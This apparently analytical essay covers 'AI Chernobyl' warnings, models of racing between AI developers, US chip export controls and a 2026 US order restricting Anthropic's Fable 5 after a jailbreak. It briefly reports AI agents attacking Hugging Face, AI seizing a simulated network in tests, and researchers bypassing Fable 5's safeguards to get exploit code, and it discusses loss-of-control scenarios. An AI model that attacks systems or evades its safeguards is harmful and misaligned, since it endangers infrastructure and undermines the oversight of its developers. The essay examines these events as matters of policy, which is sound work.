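A 2023 CNAS article used Chernobyl as a warning about accidents in China. It points out that the Cold War arms race distracted people from the less obvious dangers of civilian nuclear power, and that "a failure of simple safety measures", made worse by authoritarian bungling, caused the worst catastrophe. China's hurry to lead in AI might have a similar result.

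The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Secrecy certainly made Chernobyl worse, but democracies have cut corners too. When the Japanese company TEPCO built the Fukushima plant, engineers worried that the emergency generators stood too low, but the company kept to the original plans. In 2011 a tsunami washed the generators away. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the public came to associate both accidents with corruption, a lack of transparency and too few people making the decisions. All of these could be problems at an American AI company as well as a Chinese one.

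In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) applied the comparison to both countries. They urged Washington and Beijing to cooperate against AI disasters unrelated to war, such as someone using a model to design a new virus, and noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while competing to sell reactors abroad.

In early 2026 the comparison became popular among people worried about the AI industry itself, such as the executives in The Economist's report. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, preferred to compare AI with the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. In February he told The Guardian that the disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and that a similar moment was a real risk for AI, as Tangermann reports. He gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*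 (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised", the same month.

The Hindenburg is a more extreme comparison than Chernobyl, because passenger airships practically disappeared while nuclear power survived. The comparison has a similar weakness, though. Aeroplanes were about to take over the long routes anyway, so the fire probably hastened the airship's end, whereas AI has no better rival waiting to replace it.

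Stuart Russell, the Berkeley researcher who helped to found the IDAIS meetings, said in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* that the head of one leading AI company regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". Russell explained the reasoning in a podcast that summer, which Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The executive thought that governments would not step in without a disaster, and that the alternative was a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

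Both articles blur whose opinion this is. NDTV writes as if Russell himself thought only a disaster could move world leaders, and Gardels hopes "Russell is wrong". Russell was reporting what an unnamed executive had told him in private, so nobody can check the story or ask what the executive meant by "Chernobyl-scale". Russell himself demands that governments act first, by setting acceptable levels of risk for each kind of harm. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him calling governments' failure to restrain the companies "a total dereliction of duty".

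The executive's opinion is also convenient, because someone who believes that only a disaster can bring regulation has an excuse for not asking for any now. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes a broader criticism, contrasting tobacco companies, which defended themselves by casting doubt on the evidence, with AI companies, which talk constantly about future dangers. Such a strategy may explain some of executives' public statements, but it explains private remarks less well, and it is hard to see what a company gains if people expect its product to cause the next Chernobyl.

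In November, Geoffrey Hinton told The Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton was imagining a cyberattack, by AI alone or under human direction, that causes a huge power failure or takes down the financial system. He thought people could recover from it and that most world leaders would then take notice.

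Unlike most such warnings, Hinton's prediction is fairly clear and has a deadline, the end of 2027. AI has since taken over a well-protected simulated network in tests, but that doesn't prove it could keep the power off for a week. The timing seems possible, but Hinton seems overconfident. Although he gave no probability in the reported remarks, "we'll see" suggests near certainty.

Madsen (2026), in *AI-godfather slår alarm*, a Danish report of the same interview, adds that Hinton compared the attack on Hugging Face to Three Mile Island. Both events did little harm, but American utilities stopped ordering reactors after Three Mile Island, whereas OpenAI released more capable models within months of the attack. Hinton also wants much stricter safety requirements and independent checks before companies release their most advanced systems. He expects a disaster, but he hasn't concluded that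 one must come before these measures.

### Deaths, distrust and regulation

The phrase "AI Chernobyl" can mean an event that kills many people, one that destroys trust in AI or one that shocks governments into regulating it. The same disaster could do all of these, but the people who use the comparison emphasise different ones:

| Who | The event they describe | What they expect from it |
|---|---|---|
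| AI leaders questioned by Axios | An engineered pathogen | Mass death |
| Executives in The Economist's report | A catastrophe linked to AI | AI becomes "publicly toxic" |
| Wooldridge | A highly visible disaster | The public and investors abandon AI |
| Russell's unnamed executive | A Chernobyl-scale disaster | Governments finally regulate |
| Hinton | A blackout or financial collapse | World leaders pay attention |

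In the first row, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private names a killer pathogen as the greatest worry. These leaders fear for the victims. Axios calls the scenario plausible rather than likely, and doesn't say how many leaders it asked. The executives in the second row fear for their industry, and Wooldridge for his field, though they presumably care about victims too. The unnamed executive and Hinton expect serious rules only after a disaster, and Casper's remark to Wired may have been a plea not to wait for one.

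Public distrust of nuclear power has not always matched the harm accidents caused. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and contaminated the surrounding area. Csereklyei ranks the explosion as the third most serious nuclear accident, but it happened at a military site, got little press coverage in either East or West, and had no noticeable effect on nuclear power's reputation. Three Mile Island had no known victims, yet it had an enormous effect on public opinion. Publicity seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of people harmed.

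*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a visible AI accident that fell short of a catastrophe might also make the public demand stricter rules. The post suggests using the media to prepare the public beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction about AI. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, had opened in American cinemas less than two weeks before Three Mile Island. One case can't show how much the film contributed to the panic, which had other causes, including an evacuation order based on a false radiation reading. Rules prompted by panic may also target the wrong danger.

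After Chernobyl, the same fear that produced better safety rules also helped to stop nuclear construction. It would be difficult for an AI disaster to bring regulation without also causing some distrust, so an executive who hopes for one that brings sensible rules and leaves the business intact is probably hoping for too much.

### Where the comparison fails

After 1986, engineers knew where every reactor of the Chernobyl type was and could modify them one by one, and Italy could leave nuclear power by closing four plants. Copies of an open-weight AI model may be on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, so a national referendum could not remove them all. Brundage and Werner add that as the leading countries advance, it becomes easier for others to build similar systems. A loss of trust could therefore reduce the useful applications of AI more than the dangerous ones, because useful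 applications need willing customers, while a criminal who has a copy of a model can keep using it.

The Chernobyl explosion destroyed one reactor. The three others at the plant had the same flaw but didn't explode. Millions of AI agents running copies of the same model might all make the same mistake on the same day. But a company can repair a closed model for every customer within hours, while the changes to the Soviet reactors took years.

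The cause of an AI disaster might also be unclear. Radioactive dust over Sweden could only have come from a nuclear accident or a bomb, and within two days the Swedes had traced it to the Soviet Union. Software leaves no such trail, so a hospital network that fails after a cyberattack looks much the same whether an AI agent or a person wrote the commands. Tangermann mentions an American strike that killed more than 160 people at an Iranian school in 2026, after which the military refused to say whether it had used AI in the planning. The public may never find out if AI contributed, and many people will suspect it did even if it didn't. An AI disaster could therefore kill many people without affecting trust in AI, just as Kyshtym didn't affect trust in nuclear power, or a disaster could ruin the reputation of an AI system that had nothing to do with it.

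People would also find AI harder to give up than nuclear power. Coal plants and reactors supply the same electricity, so voters who rejected nuclear power noticed little difference at home. More than a billion people use AI directly, and many would miss it. Nuclear power also had rich, well-organised competitors, such as coal and oil, that gained from its decline. AI has many critics, but no comparable industry would sell more if people stopped using it. Both differences suggest that trust in AI, or at least its use, would survive a disaster better than nuclear power did.

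Another difference is that the risks of AI are harder to estimate, which complicates Russell's proposal to set acceptable levels of risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often each pump and valve will fail and combine the results. Csereklyei cites estimates of one accident in every 100,000 to 10 million years of reactor operation. Even at the higher rate, the world's 441 reactors would have one accident in about 230 years, yet the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened within 32 years. The older reactors may have been less safe than the estimates assumed, or the estimates may have left out human error. AI developers have no accepted way to make even this sort of calculation, because nobody can list all the ways a model might fail.

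The most important difference is that the worst AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. Chernobyl burned for ten days, and afterwards the survivors wrote conventions and rebuilt control systems. The executive's hope that a disaster will bring regulation depends on a smaller catastrophe coming first, which is not guaranteed. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton talks mostly about superintelligent AI that "could easily get rid of us". People could not recover from that as they could from the blackout he had described two weeks earlier.

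A smaller disaster could also come too late. Russell distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier one, when too little time remains to solve the problem of control. Most people he talks to think this earlier moment has already passed. They may be wrong, since nobody knows how long a solution will take or how much time is left. But if they are right, even a disaster that convinced every government would have to lead to a halt or a long delay in AI development, because better safety rules alone would not leave enough time to find a solution.

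## Whether racing and US restrictions raise the risk

A developer that expects a rival to release a powerful model next month has a reason to skip a month of testing. The rival can reason the same way, and both may then take risks that neither would have taken alone. According to The Cairo Review, Dario Amodei warned in 2017, before he co-founded Anthropic, that an AI race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2025 he was a prominent supporter of US restrictions on chip sales to China. He may have changed his mind about racing, or concluded that a race is less dangerous when the other side is far behind.

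### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a short mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that reducing precautions can't change who wins.

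A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won one race in *n* anyway and now does so with a less safe AI. The gain and the cost are equal when

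s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Suppose both teams start out completely safe, each with an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases, which raises its payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Neither then has an advantage, and each has a payoff of 0.25, half of what it started with. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its payoff to 0.24.

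The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams to the race raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe. Enmity between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

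The effect of information is more surprising. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to treat itself as average. Once it learns that it is weak, it knows that recklessness is its only hope. In the equilibrium for this case, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams are the least careful. If everyone knows everything, the best team always wins, but it can only afford to be as safe as its lead allows:

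s = Δ/e

Δ is the lead over the second-best team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6. To overtake the leader in that case, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would leave it worse off than letting the leader win.

These findings have exceptions. At the lower enmity in the table, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

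### Objections and newer models

Nobody knows the real values of µ and *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to work out which changes make a race more dangerous, but even those conclusions depend on their assumptions.

They assume that precautions always slow a team down. But much of the work that makes a model reliable also helps it sell, because a hospital won't buy an agent that deletes its records. The assumption fits better for precautions against rare disasters, such as confining an agent during testing, which customers never see.

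They also assume a single race with one winner. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and can learn from small accidents, as OpenAI did to some extent after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In their model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas criminals could cause one with an open-weight AI model that came third or tenth. Their model is therefore mostly about loss of control and hardly covers misuse.

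Later researchers changed some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the harm from skipping precautions falls on the developer that skipped them. That assumption fits a company worried about lawsuits, but in a Chernobyl moment careful developers would lose public trust too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit-sharing to the original model. If the winner must share its profits, losing is less bad for the others, which has much the same effect as lowering enmity.

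In 2026 researchers also tested how people behave in such a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which also has language models play this kind of game, sets out the rules. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. After the fifth round and each later one, the game has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Every unsafe choice adds to the chance that the player loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. This is evidence about people rather than perfectly rational teams, though players in an experiment are not chief executives or presidents.

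*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a model in which two companies' research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and the companies can hide their newest AI systems for a while. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises what seems to be the same model, by Fudenberg and Koh. The companies race forever if the risk is low. They don't if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

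This nearly reverses Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. In their model, teams act only once, and knowing less makes them more cautious. Companies that interact repeatedly can agree to go slowly, but only if each can see whether the other is cheating. The newer assumption of repeated interaction seems closer to the situation of the United States and China, and it supports the Venice signers' request for ways to check each other's claims.

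*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for the rewards, disregard for harm to others, and competition with rivals. The first two would remain even if a developer had no rivals, so a truce between China and the US would reduce the temptation to cut corners but not remove it.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The main US restrictions are on chips, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them and the best come from American companies such as Nvidia.

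- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, from a Washington think tank, the restrictions aimed to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac".
- **October 2023:** Commerce closes loopholes in the first rule. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits.
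- **December 2024:** Commerce adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies had been able to buy it in massive volumes.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights. In May the Trump administration says it won't enforce the rule.
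- **April 2025:** The Trump administration bans the H20. Three months later it says it will license sales after all, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.
- **January 2026:** Commerce begins to consider licences for the H200, a much better chip, case by case.
- **May 2026:** About ten Chinese companies have American permission to buy H200s, but none have shipped, partly because of security concerns in Beijing, as TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports.
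- **November 2026:** Commerce restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The US government takes 25% on the H200 sales. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that it collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for a compulsory security review. This may be illegal, since Congress has banned fees for export licences and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The chip companies have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won. The arrangement also weakens the security argument for the restrictions, because a 25% payment doesn't reduce any dangerous advantage a chip would give China.

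The November rule is stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

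Commerce also now requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips leaking from these countries. Some chips from $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed may have ended up in China.

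The leaks seem to have been large. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Selina Xu may have been right that large-scale smuggling could hardly go unnoticed, but evidently it wasn't stopped.

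### The order to Anthropic

Until June 2026, American export controls had mostly affected hardware. That month, the government used them to restrict access to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a specific frontier model.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, explains that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, seeking exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

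The two sides still cooperated on testing. Government testers examined Fable 5 and approved it before its release on 9 June, according to a person close to Anthropic cited by the Miami Herald. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

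Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

#### The reasons for the order

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company later traced this to a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

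Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

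The government's worry had some basis, though. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic had said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous skills. A minor bypass three days after release could reasonably make an official wonder how long the other safeguards would last. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that if Mythos is such a big risk, Fable 5 potentially is too.

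Some people suspected a political motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that a feud with Anthropic was not the only reason for the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But OpenAI got a request before its general release, while Anthropic got an order after its own release, so the bad relations may have affected how the government treated Anthropic.

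#### The legal basis

The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had often sent chip companies private "is-informed" letters like this, Just Security notes. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. Commerce had apparently never used it before.

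It is doubtful that either power covers what the government did. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

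Commerce's best argument may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with working backwards from a finished program to its source code. That is also possible with effort, but the rule on releases to foreigners excludes finished programs. The order was also oddly broad, because it used a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to ban Canadians and Britons.

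On 18 June, House members wrote to Lutnick about the order's implications for American competitiveness, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it the following week, before any known ruling. The November chip rule avoids part of the legal problem because it controls the chips that go into a data centre.

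#### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after a review of what he called "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

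In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

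The extra testing improves safety, and so does the scale if companies adopt it, because a government that can distinguish a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one has less reason to switch everything off. But Anthropic had worked with government testers before the order, so the two sides might have agreed to most of this without it. The order didn't stop anyone else from developing models, and it was too brief to be the pause that safety campaigners wanted, although Albergotti suggested at the time that the White House might have imposed one.

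### Whether restrictions buy time

Supporters of restrictions argue that a longer American lead gives American companies time to be careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. Restrictions are meant to increase the lead, but they may also increase enmity. If a policy lengthens the lead by 20% and raises enmity by 30%, the leader is about 8% less safe. Supporters can therefore be right that restrictions lengthen the lead, and critics right that they raise enmity, while the two sides still disagree about whether restrictions help.

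*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the chance that AI is safe after a time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is now the mathematical constant and λ is the speed at which researchers learn to make AI safe. If λ were 0.2 a year, five years of work would give a 63% chance of safety, and another six months would raise it to 67%. Nobody knows the real λ, and the basic model treats it as fixed, although it depends on how much people spend on safety. Six extra months may not make AI any safer if companies use them to make models more capable.

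The gap between American and Chinese models is only a few months and has not visibly widened since 2023. If chip controls worked as CSIS describes, four years of them should have produced a clearer American lead.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the gap would have closed completely without them. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power. This is plausible, since Chinese companies have been short of chips. But if a million restricted chips did reach China, the controls were far from complete, and no one can observe what Chinese companies would have built with free access to Nvidia's products. The controls probably delayed them by some months, though it is hard to say how many.

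A bigger problem for this argument is that the leader's closest rival is usually another American company. Even if chip controls had put the best Chinese model much further behind in June 2026, OpenAI would still have been just behind Anthropic. A longer lead over China would help only if the American companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

Restrictions could also give defenders more time, which seems more promising. If a chip shortage delays a Chinese open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by three months, hospitals and power companies have three more months to repair their software. They benefit even if no American company slows down. The June order temporarily did the opposite by taking Fable 5 away from defenders in every country while anyone could still download GLM-5.2.

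### Whether restrictions make the race more dangerous

The Cairo Review argues that the restrictions have turned competition into something close to a conflict. By May 2025, China had responded by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for products such as electric cars. The essay also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with those chips.

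Americans called for a slower pace in September, and the Chinese suspicion of those calls is some evidence that the restrictions have damaged trust. But the two governments were also fighting over tariffs, and Built In notes that the chip controls changed along with that dispute. So it is unclear how much of the hostility comes from the controls.

Falling behind may itself make developers less careful. It did in the 2026 experiment, and it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when each team knows only its own capability. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, a team that is far enough behind gives up on winning, and the leader has less reason to take risks. A rival slightly behind is therefore more dangerous than one far behind. The controls have left Chinese companies a few months behind, close enough to hope to catch up.

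#### Chinese self-reliance

There is fairly good evidence that export controls encourage China to make its own chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese customers showed little interest in the more advanced domestic products before the controls and have since shifted noticeably towards Chinese suppliers, though it notes that comprehensive data are not available. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H20 and H200 chips, even with American permission, is further evidence. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

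If that industry catches up, the United States will lose its main means of slowing Chinese AI. It could also lose a way to verify an agreement. The Venice signers suggested chip-based checks, which would be easier to arrange while a few American companies design nearly all the chips. Once China makes its own, nobody can build such checks into them without Beijing's help.

The repeated changes of policy may have been worse than either strict controls or none. Each ban gave Chinese companies another reason not to depend on American suppliers, and the US then gave up part of the lead it was trying to protect when it relaxed the ban. Ball made a similar point in June, when he contrasted the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China with its ban on Britons using Fable 5.

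#### Joint work on safety

The Cairo Review essay goes too far in saying that American policy has blocked progress on an international system for AI safety. All five IDAIS meetings took place after the first chip controls. In February 2025 the essay's author was in the room in Paris when China presented its new AI safety institute. The US and Chinese governments themselves agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

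Some supporters of controls hope that isolating rivals will eventually persuade them to accept a bargain on American terms. The September agreement is weak evidence for this theory, because a channel for reporting incidents suits both countries and falls well short of such a bargain. The two governments could equally be cooperating on a shared danger despite the controls.

The June order obstructed safety work more directly than the chip rules did. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, though no figures yet confirm this. The effect on testing is clearer, because Anthropic would have needed a licence to let foreign nationals continue that work. They included the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had spent the weeks before the launch helping to look for weaknesses in Fable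 5's safeguards.

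## What the two governments have done

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working, and neither government had agreed to limit what its companies may build. Official conduct is a useful test of concern because some of it requires sacrifice. A speech about the dangers of AI requires almost none, unlike a rule that slows down a leading company or a decision to tell a rival about an accident.

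### China

In his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He spoke four days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so he wasn't responding to that news.

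The speech was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In January he had raised the danger at a meeting of Communist Party leaders, but only about future technologies in general. Arcesati wasn't sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The strongest hint she found that he meant misbehaving models was his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks". An inherent risk presumably comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it.

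Xi's promises were much more specific about spreading AI than about making it safe. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. He gave no number, budget or deadline for safety work. Just after his warnings about risk, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American export controls.

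Still, the speech probably marked a change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety used to come at the bottom of Chinese leaders' speeches, and that officials saw the dangers of general-purpose models as distant while Chinese models lagged. This fits the theory of Huawei's Eric Xu that developers need more advanced models before they can "feel the risks". Lu also thought Beijing might want credit abroad for sharing other countries' worries. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release, although Xi had just praised open source. Such rules would be much stronger evidence of concern than a speech, because they would hold back companies that Beijing wants to succeed.

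Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out the risks officials want developers to manage, has a passage on self-accelerating AI, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. Earlier versions were guidance rather than law, and if this one is too, the passage doesn't oblige any company to act. But officials have now taken up an idea that many people on Weibo had dismissed as impossible or years away.

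The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. It is a network rather than an agency, and its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a private workshop that the association organised during the Shanghai conference. More than 70 people attended, including some from the United States and Britain. Andrew Yao, who has signed every IDAIS statement, listed the main dangers as misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people stop thinking for themselves. Other speakers presented safety tests and a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety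 work is.

The association's members ran the tests, and the association is not known to have published anything like the British institute's results on its cyber ranges. For now it mostly brings people together, which has some value because foreign governments that want to discuss AI safety with China need a contact.

Beijing's complaints in September of American "fearmongering" were mainly a refusal to slow down at Washington's request. The security minister's essay on AI risks suggests that Beijing does not think AI is harmless.

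### The United States

Donald Trump's stated policy is for America to win the AI race. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in July that America must be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" and that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period". He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

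His administration has been more cautious than that suggests. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. In May, the government's testing centre, CAISI, also agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

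The early access is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licences for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before letting foreigners use Fable 5. An export licence is legally different from permission to release a model. Evidently the administration will act quickly when it sees a threat to national security but does not want a permanent system of safety rules. In a memorandum on 5 June, Trump also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, which gives those companies a reason to impose fewer limits.

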